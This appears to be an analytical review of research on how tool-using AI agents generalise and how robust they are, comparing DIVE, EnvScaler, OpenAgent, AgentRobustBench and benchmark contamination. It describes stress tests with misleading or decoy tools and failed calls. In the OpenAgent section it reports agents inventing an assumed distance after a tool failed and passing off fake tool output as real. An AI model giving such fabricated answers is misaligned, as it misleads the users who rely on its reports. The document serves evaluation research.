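DIVE-8B gains an average of 28.1 points over its base model across six L2 scores (totals of 258.1 and 89.8) and 16.5 points across four L3 scores (totals of 117.9 and 52.1). The average gain across all ten scores is 23.4 points. Chen and colleagues report 22.2 because they merge the two parts of FinSearchComp into one score, which leaves nine benchmarks.

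| Gain in points | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From SFT | 22.4 | 21.9 | 11.0 |
| From the RL that followed | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

The total gain is only 1.5 points smaller on L2 than on L1, so leaving the training generator makes almost no difference. Nearly all of the difference between L2 and L3 arises during SFT. This fits the idea that imitation ties an agent to its training conditions more than RL does. But RL came after SFT, and it had less left to add on L2 because SFT had already brought the agent within about seven points of the model it imitated.

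### Distance or difficulty

The smaller gain on L3 could mean that the training is less useful there, or that L3 scores are harder to raise. Qwen3-8B starts at similar scores on both tiers, 15.0 on L2 and 13.0 on L3, so the starting points don't explain the difference. L3 is also not harder for every model, since GPT-OSS-120B scores about the same on both tiers and Claude-4-Sonnet averages 42.2 on L2 and 55.2 on L3. Their training may have included a lot of software engineering, though, so L3 may not be far from what they were trained on.

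One way to allow for difficulty is to treat GPT-OSS-120B's score as a realistic target and ask how much of the distance to it DIVE-8B covered:

share = (DIVE-8B − Qwen3-8B) / (GPT-OSS-120B − Qwen3-8B).

| | Points to the target | Points gained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 107% |
| L2 average | 29.1 | 28.1 | 96% |
| L3 average | 29.5 | 16.5 | 56% |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 32.0 | 32.0 | 100% |
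| Toolathlon | 8.9 | 7.4 | 83% |
| MedAgentBench | 25.9 | 18.9 | 73% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 51.2 | 7.5 | 15% |

The shares fall from tier to tier, as expected if distance matters, but most of the fall comes from SWE-bench. Without it, the L3 share is 87%. The L2 share also depends heavily on one benchmark, FinSearchComp, where DIVE-8B overtook its teacher. Without FinSearchComp, the L2 share is 78%, lower than the L3 share without SWE-bench.

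Dropping benchmarks until a difference disappears doesn't prove that there is no difference. FinSearchComp's questions also resemble the finance tasks in training, so a large gain there is expected if gains shrink as tasks get further from training. Still, the 12-point gap between the tiers is not a general effect of specialised tools. DIVE-8B covered a larger share of the distance on three of the four L3 benchmarks, all with new tools and new tasks, than on BrowseComp, an L2 benchmark where it covered 59%.

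SWE-Dev-8B provides a direct check on DIVE-8B's weakest result, its small gain on SWE-bench. SWE-Dev-8B was trained on software engineering tasks close to those in SWE-bench, and it scored 19.5%, the best of any 8B agent in the comparison. DIVE-8B scored 18.3% without such training. The difference is six of 500 tasks and could be chance. If training on similar tasks gets an 8B model only to 19.5%, DIVE-8B's small gain probably has more to do with how hard SWE-bench is for a model of this size than with distance from its training data. However, SWE-Dev's data may not be very good, and testing a second agent with different software training would help show whether that is the reason.

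### Agents that training made worse

Training can also make a model worse at another task, which researchers call negative transfer. The table gives each agent's average change from Qwen3-8B, in points.

| Agent | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE-8B | +29.5 | +28.1 | +16.5 |
| WebExplorer-8B | +6.1 | +16.8 | −5.8 |
| SWE-Dev-8B | +0.8 | +1.3 | −3.9 |
| EnvScaler-8B | +2.4 | +6.3 | +8.1 |

Chen and colleagues cite WebExplorer's loss of 5.8 points on L3 as evidence that specialist agents transfer poorly. Nearly all of that loss comes from MedAgentBench, where its score fell from 38.4% to 17.8%. Its score fell by 3.8 points on SWE-bench and 0.6 on Toolathlon, and rose by 2.0 on the Finance Agent Benchmark. Its average across those three benchmarks fell only from 4.6% to 3.8%.

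The harm may not have been confined to medical records, because the base model, Qwen3-8B, scored too low on two of the other benchmarks to show a clear drop. It scored 2.0% on the Finance Agent Benchmark and 0.9% on Toolathlon. Toolathlon has 108 tasks, each run three times, so 0.9% is three successes in 324 attempts, and WebExplorer's 0.3% is one. Only the base model's scores on MedAgentBench and SWE-bench were high enough to show a clear drop, and WebExplorer lost about half of the MedAgentBench score and a third of the SWE-bench score. A stronger base model would make a better test of negative transfer, because its scores could fall clearly on all four benchmarks.

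SWE-Dev-8B lost even more on MedAgentBench, falling 24.2 points to 14.2%. This lowered its L3 average, even though software training had raised its score on SWE-bench, also an L3 benchmark, by 8.7 points, and it leads the 8B agents there. A developer who saw only the average would conclude that the training had hurt SWE-Dev with specialised tools, and would miss the gain on SWE-bench.

*Gym-V* (2026), a study of agents that work from images, offers a general explanation for such losses. Its strongest cases of negative transfer occurred when training taught a "default strategy" that worked in one domain and was wrong in another. A default that made an agent fail two of MedAgentBench's ten task templates would lower its score by about 20 points, roughly what WebExplorer lost. This explanation of WebExplorer's loss is a guess, since a habit of searching too long or answering too early could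 lower the score as much.

Narrow training sources in *Gym-V* also helped fewer other domains. Gains in other domains totalled 17.1 points after training on geometry puzzles and 33.1 after training on cognition puzzles. These totals count every loss as zero, so they don't show whether a source harmed other domains.

### Tiers for a different training set

The tiers describe distance from *DIVE*'s data, but the comparison applies them to agents trained on other data. EnvScaler-8B is the clearest example. In *EnvScaler*, Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) generated 191 simulated applications, each a Python program with its own records, rules and tools. A language model inferred from existing collections of tasks what sort of system each task would need, then planned that system's records and wrote its tools. The average application has about ten tools that look things up and eight that change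 something.

One model tested each application with 100 calls, including some that should fail, and another compared each result with the code and the change in the records. Song and colleagues discarded applications in which fewer than 85% of calls behaved as expected. They then generated about 7,000 scenarios, each with a starting state, a task and small programs that check the final state. The agent's reward is the share of these checks that it passes.

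EnvScaler-8B was trained in stateful environments that, according to Song and colleagues, hardly cover web search. If the benchmarks were labelled against its training data, MedAgentBench, SWE-bench and Toolathlon would lose their environment label, and GAIA would probably gain a tool-pool label. The results fit this relabelling. EnvScaler-8B is the only one of the four trained agents that gained more on L3 than on L2, and it almost equals DIVE-8B on MedAgentBench.

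The individual scores suggest that practice with changing records does not explain EnvScaler-8B's L3 gain. Most of that gain came from MedAgentBench, whose records never change, and the Finance Agent Benchmark, whose environment is stateless. On SWE-bench and Toolathlon, which do keep state, EnvScaler-8B gained just 0.7 and 1.3 points, while DIVE-8B gained more than seven on each after training almost entirely on lookups. SWE-Dev-8B, which also trained in a setting where its edits persist, lost 24 points on MedAgentBench.

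The variety of tools in training may be a better explanation. The two agents that trained with many toolsets improved on MedAgentBench, while the two with narrow training got worse. That agrees with Chen and colleagues' scaling experiments, though four agents from different teams are a weak basis for a rule. The agents also trained on different amounts of data. EnvScaler's SFT used about 9,000 recorded runs and a smaller teacher, while DIVE's used 48,000. Chen and colleagues calculate that DIVE's average gain is 3.2 times EnvScaler's, but some of that difference could come from DIVE's having about five times as many examples.

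Distance from training alone doesn't explain some of EnvScaler's L2 results. Its HLE score fell by 3.6 points and its BrowseComp score barely changed, as one would expect without practice in web research. But its score on xbench-DeepSearch, another web-research benchmark, rose by 21.7 points.

Song and colleagues tested the effect of distance more directly. They measured how closely the description and tools of each simulated application resembled those in a multi-turn version of BFCL, the function-calling benchmark. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on the more similar half of the applications and another on the less similar half. Both copies improved clearly on BFCL, with only a minor difference between them, so the learned skills were evidently not tied to particular subjects. However, all the applications had the same call format and the same kind of persistent records, so even the less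 similar half was close to the test in those respects.

Gaps in the training data still mattered. BFCL includes tasks in which a necessary function is missing and the agent has to say so. EnvScaler's SFT data had no such cases. After SFT, Qwen3-8B's score on these tasks went from 33.5% to 33.0%, while its score on ordinary BFCL tasks rose from 32.0% to 47.0%. On most scales, a missing tool would not count as a large distance from the training data, even though this training failed to cover it.

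### Other graded schemes

In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) use three grades that separate distance from difficulty better than *DIVE*'s tiers do. Their agent, SMITH, writes its own tools. It reads four solved examples and writes a Python function with a description. It then has to answer new questions by calling the function while seeing only the description.

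The first tier, "seen", has harder versions of the 13 kinds of puzzle used in training, such as converting numbers between bases. The second, "unseen", has ten other kinds of puzzle from the same collection, such as calendar arithmetic. The third has questions from outside the collection, about very long tables and about images. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four methods that all use Qwen3-4B.

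| Method | Seen | Unseen | Tables | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT (no added training) | 74.1 | 76.5 | 30.0 | 21.9 |
| ReTool (imitates a 32B model) | 92.2 | 63.2 | 3.0 | 26.1 |
| LATM (imitates GPT-4.1) | 81.7 | 65.8 | 7.1 | 56.0 |
| SMITH (RL) | 85.2 | 79.9 | 40.4 | 42.6 |

Methods without added training serve as a control, because the distinction between seen and unseen puzzles doesn't apply to them. Tam and colleagues tested six, and for five of them the scores on the two sets differed by no more than about four points, so the unseen puzzles are not much harder in themselves. ReTool's drop of 29 points is therefore mostly an effect of its training. It has the highest score of all nine methods on the seen puzzles and comes sixth on the unseen ones. SMITH dropped by 5.3 points.

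The third grade is harder to interpret. LATM has the best score on images and almost the worst on tables, so an average of the two would not describe its performance on either. Tam and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1's example tools already contained useful operations for images. If so, the image questions were "out of domain" for SMITH but not entirely so for LATM. The same problem arises when *DIVE*'s tiers are applied to EnvScaler.

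A scheme can also grade benchmarks by what they measure. The survey by Hu and colleagues uses three levels, which test whether an agent makes correct tool calls, completes a task with tools, and can keep working in an environment that responds to its actions. BFCL is in the first level, SWE-bench in the second and GAIA in the third. *DIVE* reverses the last two, placing GAIA in L2 and SWE-bench in L3. Both orders are valid, but the survey's "level 3" and *DIVE*'s "L3" are almost unrelated.

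### Whether rankings carry over

Someone choosing an agent may care less about exact benchmark scores than about whether the top-scoring agent will also be the best at the intended job. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* that rankings based on average scores do not carry over to new settings. They propose judging benchmarks and agents by predictive validity, the correlation between agents' ranks on the original test and their ranks on a different one.

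Their main evidence is a competition on maintaining industrial equipment, which *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The two papers share a lead author, Dhaval Patel of IBM, who also helped to create the competition's benchmark. All teams had to use the same model, Llama-3-70B. In the planning track they could change the instructions that produce a plan, and in the execution track they could change the software that carries it out. They developed their entries on 11 public scenarios, and the organisers then tested each team's best entry on 11 hidden ones with kinds of equipment the teams had not seen.

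Spearman's correlation, ρ, compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Correlation between rankings, ρ | 0.69 | −0.13 |

In the execution track, the public leader fell from 72.7% to 45.5%, and two teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%. Each score covers only 11 scenarios, so one scenario is worth about nine points. The leader went from eight solved scenarios to five, and the other two teams went from five to seven. A team that can solve half of such scenarios would often score 15 points above or below 50% by chance. The 13 teams had only five different public scores, so much of the public ranking consisted of ties.

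A correlation near zero is therefore possible even if the order of the teams' true abilities stayed the same. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* gives a 95% interval of −0.64 to 0.45 for the execution result and describes it as only suggestive. The study lacks a control: a second set of public scenarios with familiar equipment. If rankings agreed well between the two familiar sets but poorly between familiar and new equipment, the new equipment would be the likely cause. If they agreed poorly in both cases, the test was too short.

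The lower planning scores on hidden scenarios also have more than one possible cause. The organisers chose each team's highest public score from up to 50 attempts, so the chosen scores probably reflected luck as well as skill. The public test also could not distinguish very different entries. An entry that was practically the organisers' template tied for first place with one whose instructions were 12 times as long.

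The competition was also unusual in ranking scaffolds, the software that teams adjusted around a fixed model. The results therefore concern how well scaffolds carry over, and provide little evidence about agents such as WebExplorer whose training changed the model itself.

Rankings can change without any new setting. The organisers meant one component to make up 10% of the final score, but they recorded it on a scale from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100. With the scale corrected, the first two teams would have swapped places. Patel and colleagues also tried 80 combinations of weights and scales, and the official winner came first in 44% of them.

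*Beyond Static Leaderboards* also draws on a 2026 study by Bandel and others, which found rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.85 among six agent benchmarks. It also cites a test of agents that predict machine failures. Success in that test was 84.1% for bearings and 42.7% for motors, and rewriting precise requests in the vague style of a machine operator lowered it from 80.6% to 48.6%. These last two results are drops in score, which would not change a ranking if every agent dropped by a similar amount. The paper also cites a 2019 study of image classifiers by Recht and colleagues as a case where rankings changed, but that study is better known for finding that accuracy fell on a new test set while the order of the models hardly changed.

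To test their position, the authors propose three kinds of new setting: a random part of the same benchmark, a type of equipment left out of the ranking, and reworded versions of the same tasks. One of their conditions for being right is that ρ stays below 0.85 in at least two of the three. That is easy to satisfy with a short test, because noise alone lowers the correlation. They also suggest a score that rewards reliable agents:

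PV = α × average score − β × variation in rank across settings − γ × spread of scores across scenarios.

They have not yet chosen the weights α, β and γ or run the experiment. If each scenario were scored only as pass or fail, the last term, which uses the interquartile range, could penalise a better agent more than a worse one. The range would be 1 for an agent that passes 70% of scenarios and 0 for one that passes 20%.

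*DIVE*'s results allow a rough check outside industrial maintenance. Its 11 models, counting DIVE-8B once, rank fairly similarly by L2 average and by L3 average (ρ = 0.79). But six of the models are far larger than the other five, and almost any benchmark would put most of the large ones on top. Within the two groups, ρ is 0.6 for the six large models and 0.3 for the five 8B models, mainly because WebExplorer drops from second place to last among the 8B models. These figures are very uncertain with so few models, but they illustrate how a wide range of model sizes can make a benchmark look better at predicting rankings than it is for someone choosing between similar models.

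## Experiments that change one thing at a time

Comparing scores across benchmarks cannot isolate the effect of a single factor on an agent's performance. For example, *DIVE* gives MedAgentBench the same labels as SWE-bench Verified and Toolathlon, plus a shift in protocol. DIVE-8B scores 57.3% on MedAgentBench but averages 13.3% on the other two. Attributing this 44-point difference to the protocol would imply that an unfamiliar call format improves performance, which is implausible.

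The result is absurd because the benchmarks also differ in difficulty, length and scoring, and the subtraction counts the effects of all these differences as effects of the protocol.

The effects of task and toolset are even harder to separate because the two always shift together in *DIVE*. If an agent's score drops 20 points when both shift, the result is equally consistent with the new tasks causing all of the drop, half of it or none of it, and the new toolset causing the rest. Adding more benchmarks that shift both would not separate the two effects.

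### The cost of a change

A better experiment runs the same tasks twice, once under the training conditions and once with a single change. Difficulty, length and scoring then stay the same unless the change itself affects them. The Meta study did something similar in training when it added irrelevant details to an environment.

A score can still fall for two reasons. The change may make the tasks harder for any agent, or training may have made this agent dependent on the old conditions. A reference model without that training helps to tell these apart. If S₀ is a model's score without the change and S₁ its score with it, then

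cost = (S₀ − S₁)_trained − (S₀ − S₁)_reference.

The natural baseline is the same model before training. Suppose a library renames all of its agent's tools and changes nothing else.

| Invented scores | Old names | New names | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Same model before training | 50 | 45 | 5 |

The new names seem to be slightly harder for any model, which explains 5 points of the agent's 20-point drop, and the other 15 come from its training.

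This reasoning fails if the change is harder for the reference model for reasons that don't apply to the trained agent. Suppose the new names are long, and the untrained model often misspells long names, but training happens to fix this. The untrained model's drop might then be 25 points, and the formula would give −5, as if training had made the agent less sensitive to renaming. A model from another company is an even riskier reference, because its training may have included the old names.

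Low scores cause a different problem, because a reference model that scores 10% cannot lose 20 points. If an agent falls from 90% to 70% and the reference falls from 50% to 39%, the agent loses 9 more points than the reference, but both keep about 78% of their original scores. Neither measure is right in general, so an extra loss is most convincing when both show it.

### OpenAgent

*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv et al., ICML 2026) uses the same-task design in its OpenAgent experiments. The sandbox contains 12 tools and public data on places in Beijing. Most of the tools look up one fact from another, and they work in only one direction. For example, one tool turns a name into coordinates and another turns a phone number into a name, so an agent that starts with a phone number has to look up the name before it can find the coordinates. The researchers replaced all place names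 and phone numbers with random strings so the model could not answer from memory.

Lv and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 tasks of one to six steps, one with SFT for 800 training steps and the other with RL for 280. They tested both on 880 tasks about places other than those in the training tasks. The "closed" version of the test keeps the training tools and the usual kinds of request, and no tool fails. Each "open" version changes one aspect of the closed version.

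The table gives accuracy in per cent, from the paper's detailed results, and how many percentage points accuracy fell after each change, with the untrained model as the reference. Where the researchers altered several tools one at a time, the figures are averages.

| Change | Untrained | SFT | RL | Cost for SFT | Cost for RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 | – | – |
| Keyword in the call | 31.8 | 81.6 | 92.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
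| Format of results | 29.3 | 82.2 | 90.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Shortcut tool | 28.7 | 81.0 | 90.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Synonyms as tool names | 27.2 | 78.5 | 90.3 | 1.7 | −1.0 |
| Random codes as tool names | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 | 10.2 | −1.6 |
| Misleading tool names | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 | 24.0 | 14.2 |
| New rule in a description | 29.2 | 72.7 | 92.4 | 9.5 | −1.2 |
| Reversed tool order | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 | 33.5 | 38.6 |
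| Indirect or vague request | 20.9 | 78.3 | 74.8 | −4.4 | 8.2 |
| Irrelevant text in the request | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 | −8.3 | 15.0 |
| Tool returns an error | 22.2 | 55.3 | 67.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| Tool returns nothing | 19.8 | 55.2 | 62.5 | 17.5 | 19.3 |
| Error names a replacement tool | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 | 18.7 | −3.9 |
| Error gives a corrected value | 29.5 | 57.6 | 83.7 | 24.8 | 7.8 |
| New domain (medical registration) | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 | 20.6 | 1.0 |

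Changing the keyword `args` to `arguments` reduced performance very little, as did returning results as loose text instead of JSON. Because these edits are small, they are weak evidence about the effect of switching from function calls to web requests, as in MedAgentBench.

The three changes to tool names suggest that the SFT agent relied heavily on names. Its score fell by 1.7 points with synonyms, 10.2 with random codes and 24.0 with misleading names. In the misleading version, a familiar tool keeps its name but gets a new description, and a tool with a new name performs its original function. For example, `search_map_coordinates` is described as always returning the coordinates of the Eiffel Tower, as test data. In one failed run, an agent called this tool anyway and reported the result as the location of a place in Beijing.

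Reversing the tool order caused the largest drop in score for both agents. For instance, a tool that turns a name into a phone number replaced one that turned a phone number into a name. The new tool also has a new name, but synonyms lowered scores so little that renaming probably explains only a small part of the drop. The size of the drop is less certain, because the paper's detailed results imply 42.6 points for the SFT agent and 9.1 for the untrained model, while its summary table gives the 28.0 and 8.5 quoted in the section on new combinations of tools.

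The reference model had only 29.3 points of accuracy to lose, which makes some of the other differences in accuracy loss doubtful too. When tools returned nothing, all three models kept 67–68% of their original accuracy, so the difference disappears if we compare proportions. With random codes for names, the untrained model kept 76% of its accuracy and the SFT agent kept 79%. With misleading names, the RL agent kept a slightly larger share than the untrained model did.

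Reversing the order reduced accuracy more for the trained agents than for the untrained model. The two trained agents each kept 48% of their accuracy, while the untrained model kept 69%. The SFT agent also lost more than the untrained model under several other changes. In the new domain it kept 72% of its accuracy, compared with 91% for the untrained model. After errors that gave a corrected value, it kept 70%, while the untrained model lost nothing.

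### What the two kinds of training changed

The RL agent made much better use of informative errors than the SFT agent. The tests with failing tools included a spare tool that could do the same job, and the baseline apparently included the spare tool without any failure. The RL agent scored 89.2% on that baseline and 89.1% when the error message included an instruction to use the spare tool, while the SFT agent fell from 81.8% to 57.3%. In one run, the distance tool returned a message that it now required `mode=3`. The SFT agent mentioned the new mode but then looked up an irrelevant phone number instead of trying the distance tool again.

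This fits the argument that SFT agents handle errors badly because their training runs contain almost none. But RL agents are not more robust in general. When the researchers surrounded the request with irrelevant text, the RL agent lost 30.3 points and the SFT agent lost only 7.0.

Lv and colleagues also write that robustness declines as training continues. With misleading names, this was true of the RL agent, which kept 89% of its accuracy after 40 steps and 75% after 280. But the SFT agent kept 53% after 200 steps and 61% after 800, so it became fragile early in training and then recovered slightly.

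The SFT and RL agents both did badly on tasks with no solution, where they should have said that they couldn't answer. When a necessary tool failed and nothing could replace it, the untrained model refused to answer 12.2% of the time and the SFT agent 0.2%. When asked "What is the adname for?", with the place name missing, the SFT agent replied "adname", the dataset's word for a district. The RL agent sometimes refused, but in one run it noted that the distance tool was unavailable and then gave an assumed distance of 10,000 metres. Every training task had an answer, so neither agent was trained on cases that called for refusal, and the RL reward came from correct answers and correct formatting.

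### Training on runs that go wrong

Lv and colleagues tried to repair the SFT agent by altering 30% of its training runs, a method they call Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning (PAFT). It makes three kinds of alteration:

- **Unexpected results:** a tool returns something surprising partway through a run, and the agent recovers.
- **Fatal errors:** a necessary tool fails for good, and the agent refuses to answer.
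- **Rewording:** tool names and descriptions change but keep their meaning.

The table shows results after 800 training steps. The refusal column gives the percentage of fatal-error tasks that the agent refused, and the other columns give the change in accuracy from the closed test.

| Training | Misleading names | Replacement tool | Reversed order | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
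| Unexpected results only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
| Fatal errors only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
| Rewording only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |

These figures come from the summary table and do not match the detailed results. For example, the losses for misleading names are percentages of the original score for a single tool, not points. The comparison between rows is still informative.

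Most of the improvement came from practice with the same kind of problem as in the test. The altered runs included redirections to another tool and fatal errors, so neither was new to the agent in the test. An agent could also get a perfect refusal score by giving up after every error, but the full PAFT agent did not, since it lost only 5.3 points when the error named a replacement tool.

Reversed order is the best evidence of transfer, because none of the alterations reversed a tool.

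PAFT may also have made the agent better at the tasks in general. With misleading names, the PAFT agent scored 28.6 above the baseline after 200 steps. Misleading names are unlikely to help, so the baseline is probably the ordinary SFT agent's score. Some of PAFT's benefit may therefore be faster learning.

### Changes sorted by part of the decision process

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes single changes to tasks from five existing benchmarks. An earlier version of the paper, *When Simulation Lies*, called the benchmark RobustBench-TC. The researchers treat an agent's work as a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent observes part of a hidden state and chooses an action, which earns a reward and leads to a new state. The hidden state includes what the user really wants and whether each tool is working. They sorted 22 changes by the part of this process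 each one affects.

| Part | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typos and rewording | "Find teh type of gene mutaiton" |
| Action | Extra tools that are easy to confuse | A second `AddAgenda` with the wrong parameters |
| Reward | Misleading signs of a tool's cost or speed | A wrong tool with `_Budget` in its name but a higher listed cost |
| Transition | A failed first call | "HTTP 500 Internal Server Error" |

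The experiments use 199 original tasks and 3,522 changed versions. Across 21 models, observation changes lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, action changes mostly by 10–20, transition changes by about 30 on average, and reward changes by about 40.

The reward figure overstates how easily models are misled. Two of the six reward tests add a tool with an abbreviated name and count only that tool as correct. For the question "What is the capital of Brazil?", an agent is marked wrong if it calls `country_info.capital`, the original correct tool, instead of the added `cou_info.cap`. OpenAI's o4-mini lost about 60 points on these two tests and 13 on the other four.

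Other reward tests also add a sentence to the request, such as "Please use the quickest method", so they change two things at once. The researchers could apply the action and reward changes to only some of the 199 tasks, but they measured each drop from the score on all 199. Part of each drop could therefore come from the choice of tasks.

The transition figure has a similar weakness. After a failed call, the agent gets credit only for making the correct call on its next turn. This is sensible after a timeout, but less so after an error for invalid login details or too many requests. An agent that told the user about the invalid login would score zero. On the login and request-limit errors, o4-mini lost 61 and 64 points, compared with an average of 10 on the other four kinds of error.

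But some of the failures are real weaknesses. When a bank-balance tool timed out, one agent asked the user for an access token the user had already supplied.

### Varied training and failed calls

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether training on changed tasks helps. They started from ToolRL, an existing RL recipe that trains Qwen2.5-3B on 4,000 clean tasks. Their version, ToolRL-DR, applies observation, action and reward changes to the training tasks but includes no failed calls. "DR" stands for domain randomisation, a method from robotics in which developers vary a simulator's friction or textures so that real-world conditions are more likely to resemble something the robot was trained on.

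The table gives accuracy on clean tasks in per cent and the drop for each kind of change in points.

| Training of the 3B model | Clean tasks | Observation | Action | Reward | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 1.4 | 19.5 | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| SFT on clean tasks | 59.8 | 1.9 | 18.4 | 44.3 | 57.7 |
| ToolRL | 63.8 | 2.0 | 14.3 | 45.0 | 31.5 |
| ToolRL-DR | 64.3 | 0.9 | 14.7 | 33.1 | 23.1 |

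ToolRL-DR's transition drop is 8.4 points (27%) smaller than ToolRL's, even though ToolRL-DR never trained on failed calls. Zhou and colleagues think it learned to be more persistent. Across the six kinds of error, cases in which the agent made no second call fell from 380 to about 240, while wrong second calls rose from 428 to about 462.

This result looks less like a new skill when the untrained model's drop from failed calls is subtracted from each trained model's drop. ToolRL lost 31.5 − 23.7 = 7.8 points more than the untrained model, while ToolRL-DR lost 0.6 points less. Training on varied tasks avoided a weakness that training on clean tasks had introduced, but left the agent about as sensitive to failed calls as the untrained model. The subtraction is more trustworthy here than in OpenAgent because all four models have similar clean scores. SFT on clean tasks lost 34.0 points more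 than the untrained model, which agrees with OpenAgent's finding that SFT agents handle errors badly.

ToolRL-DR outperformed the untrained model on reward changes, but it had trained on changes of the same kind. A further experiment tested how much of the gain depended on that training. Training on observation and action changes alone raised accuracy on the reward tests from 18.8% to 23.0%. A training set of the same size that also included reward changes raised it to 30.3%. A little over a third of the total gain therefore came without training on reward changes.

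### Real tools and larger models

Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service from Amap, a Chinese mapping company, to check whether their results depended on the sandbox. They retrained both agents with it and found the same patterns. The simulated distances are therefore unlikely to have caused the results, but the check covered only one of the 12 tools, and the researchers still chose which failures to introduce.

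Zhou and colleagues link each of their changes to a bug report or a published study. For example, the default settings of LangChain, a popular scaffold, let an agent wait forever for a slow tool. Such reports are evidence that these failures happen, but not of how often. In the benchmark's transition tests, every first call fails. If only one call in 50 failed in real use, o4-mini's average drop of 27.6 points would shrink to about 0.6 points on tasks with a single call. An agent that makes 20 calls would still have a 33% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.98²⁰).

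Real failures can also last longer than the ones in the benchmark. The ToolRL agent recovered from a single timeout in 47.7% of cases, but in only 14.6% when the timeout could recur on up to three calls.

Larger models were not consistently more robust. The 8-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 lost 29.3, 25.0 and 37.7 points after failed calls. But the strongest current models are far more capable than any in this study, and some of these problems may hardly affect them. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, got a perfect score with scrambled tool names in *ScrambleToolBench*.

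OpenAgent's training was also unusually narrow. Its agents saw the same 12 tools in every task, so training gave them little incentive to use the tool descriptions. An agent trained with thousands of different toolsets, as in *DIVE*, would probably lose less performance when names are misleading or the order is reversed, but nobody has tested this in the OpenAgent sandbox.

For most commercial models, outsiders can measure how much performance drops after a change, but not how much of the drop is due to tool training, because the developer does not release the version from before that training. They would have to use another model as the reference, and the change might be harder for that model for unrelated reasons.

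Testing one change at a time also misses the effects of combined changes, and a deployed agent may face new tools, vague requests and failed calls together. Zhou and colleagues tested one combination, a typo with a misleading tool. Accuracy was 6.9%, the same as with the misleading tool alone, but a score that low leaves little room for a typo to lower it further. A better test of two changes would start from tasks that the agent usually solves and run four versions of each: unchanged, with each change alone, and with both. If the drop with both exceeded the sum of the separate drops, the changes would be making each other's effects worse.

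## Checking that a test really is out of distribution

To apply *DIVE*'s labels to a benchmark, a tester has to know what the training data contained. An agent can encounter test material in pretraining, in fine-tuning, or during the test itself if it can search the web, but *DIVE*'s labels cover only fine-tuning. The table shows who can inspect each kind of exposure for three of the models in the paper's comparison.

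| | DIVE-8B | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Alibaba, which made the base model | OpenAI | Google |
| Fine-tuning data | Chen and colleagues | OpenAI | Google |
| Pages read during the test | Whoever runs the test | Whoever runs the test | Whoever runs the test |

A test is contaminated if the model has had access to its questions or answers. Contamination is different from being in distribution, which depends on the kind of task. DIVE-Eval is in distribution but probably uncontaminated, because Chen and colleagues built its tasks from topics they kept out of training. SWE-bench Verified could be out of distribution but contaminated, because its bug fixes may have been in the base model's pretraining data.

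### Test questions in DIVE's own pipeline

GAIA, HLE and BrowseComp are labelled as task shift, although all three supplied some of the 3,000 example questions that guided *DIVE*'s generator. The paper doesn't give the number from each benchmark. If the 22 sources contributed equally, each supplied about 136 questions, which is 29% of GAIA, 11% of BrowseComp and 5% of HLE. The test uses 103 questions from GAIA's validation set. About 30 of them would then have been among the examples, or more if Chen and colleagues drew only on that set. With four examples per task, each example would have helped shape about 64 of the 48,000 SFT tasks.

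The examples could leak mostly the form of their questions, such as how many clues they contain and what sequence of steps they imply. The generator might also have borrowed a subject from an example. Answers are much less likely to have leaked, because the generator never saw the examples' answers and was told to base each answer on the results of its own tool calls. A question copied from GAIA would have fitted only if those results happened to contain its answer. The examples therefore probably make the task shift smaller than the label suggests, without revealing answers.

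DIVE-8B's scores show no obvious benefit from the overlap. Its average gain over the base model was 21.8 points on the three benchmarks that supplied examples and 34.3 points on the other three L2 scores. This comparison is weak evidence because two of the other three scores come from finance questions that resemble the training tasks.

Chen and colleagues know which questions they used, so they could run a better check. They could compare DIVE-8B's accuracy on GAIA questions inside and outside the example set, or train another agent without examples from the three benchmarks. The paper reports neither. It also doesn't describe a decontamination check, which would search the training data for test questions or close copies of them.

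### Fixes and facts that models already know

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 prompted three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its prompts to draw out memorized details. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both a task and its fix when given little more than the task's identifier.

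GPT-5 had access to the correct fixes, so it could have leaked information about them, though another model checked the strongest cases for such leaks. OpenAI published selected examples but no estimate of how many tasks each model had seen. The examples show that all three models had some exposure to the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

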